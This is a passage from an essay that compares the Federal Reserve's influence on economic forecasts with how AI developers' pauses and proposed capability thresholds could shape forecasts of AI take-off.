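Economic forecasters have a similar problem. As a post on the economics site Econlib explains, the US Federal Reserve reads forecasts of recession and inflation and tries to prevent both. Suppose forecasters predict 5% inflation, and the Fed raises interest rates until inflation falls to 2%. The forecast looks wrong, even if inflation would have reached 5% without the rate increases.

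According to the post, economists should be expected to be worse at forecasting today than 120 years ago, when the gold standard left no central bank free to offset what economists predicted. A reader replied that economic forecasters should make their forecasts conditional by stating what they assume the Fed will do.

A successful central bank also makes inflation easy to forecast. If the Fed always brought inflation back to 2%, anyone could predict 2% and be about right. Detailed knowledge of the economy would add little, because the Fed would already have acted on everything forecasters could foresee. If governments could control AI progress as closely, forecasters would only need to know how fast governments wanted it to go.

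No institution can control AI development the way the Fed can change interest rates for the whole economy. A company that pauses slows only itself, and its rivals may use the time to catch up. The Fed also acts against the changes that forecasters predict, whereas a company that expects an early take-off may speed up.

The Fed's reactions are also easier to learn. It publishes an inflation target, sets interest rates several times a year and can correct mistakes at the next meeting, and forecasters can study decades of its decisions. No leading AI developer has said what forecast would make it stop. Forecasters have only a few pauses in AI development to learn from, and a take-off could happen before they see many more.

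Some current proposals would make the comparison closer. Amodei wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that cross them without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as his second essay, also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei's essay gives no values for the thresholds. If an agency published them, forecasters could estimate when a model would reach one and how long the agency would hold it back, which would give them better grounds for an unconditional forecast.
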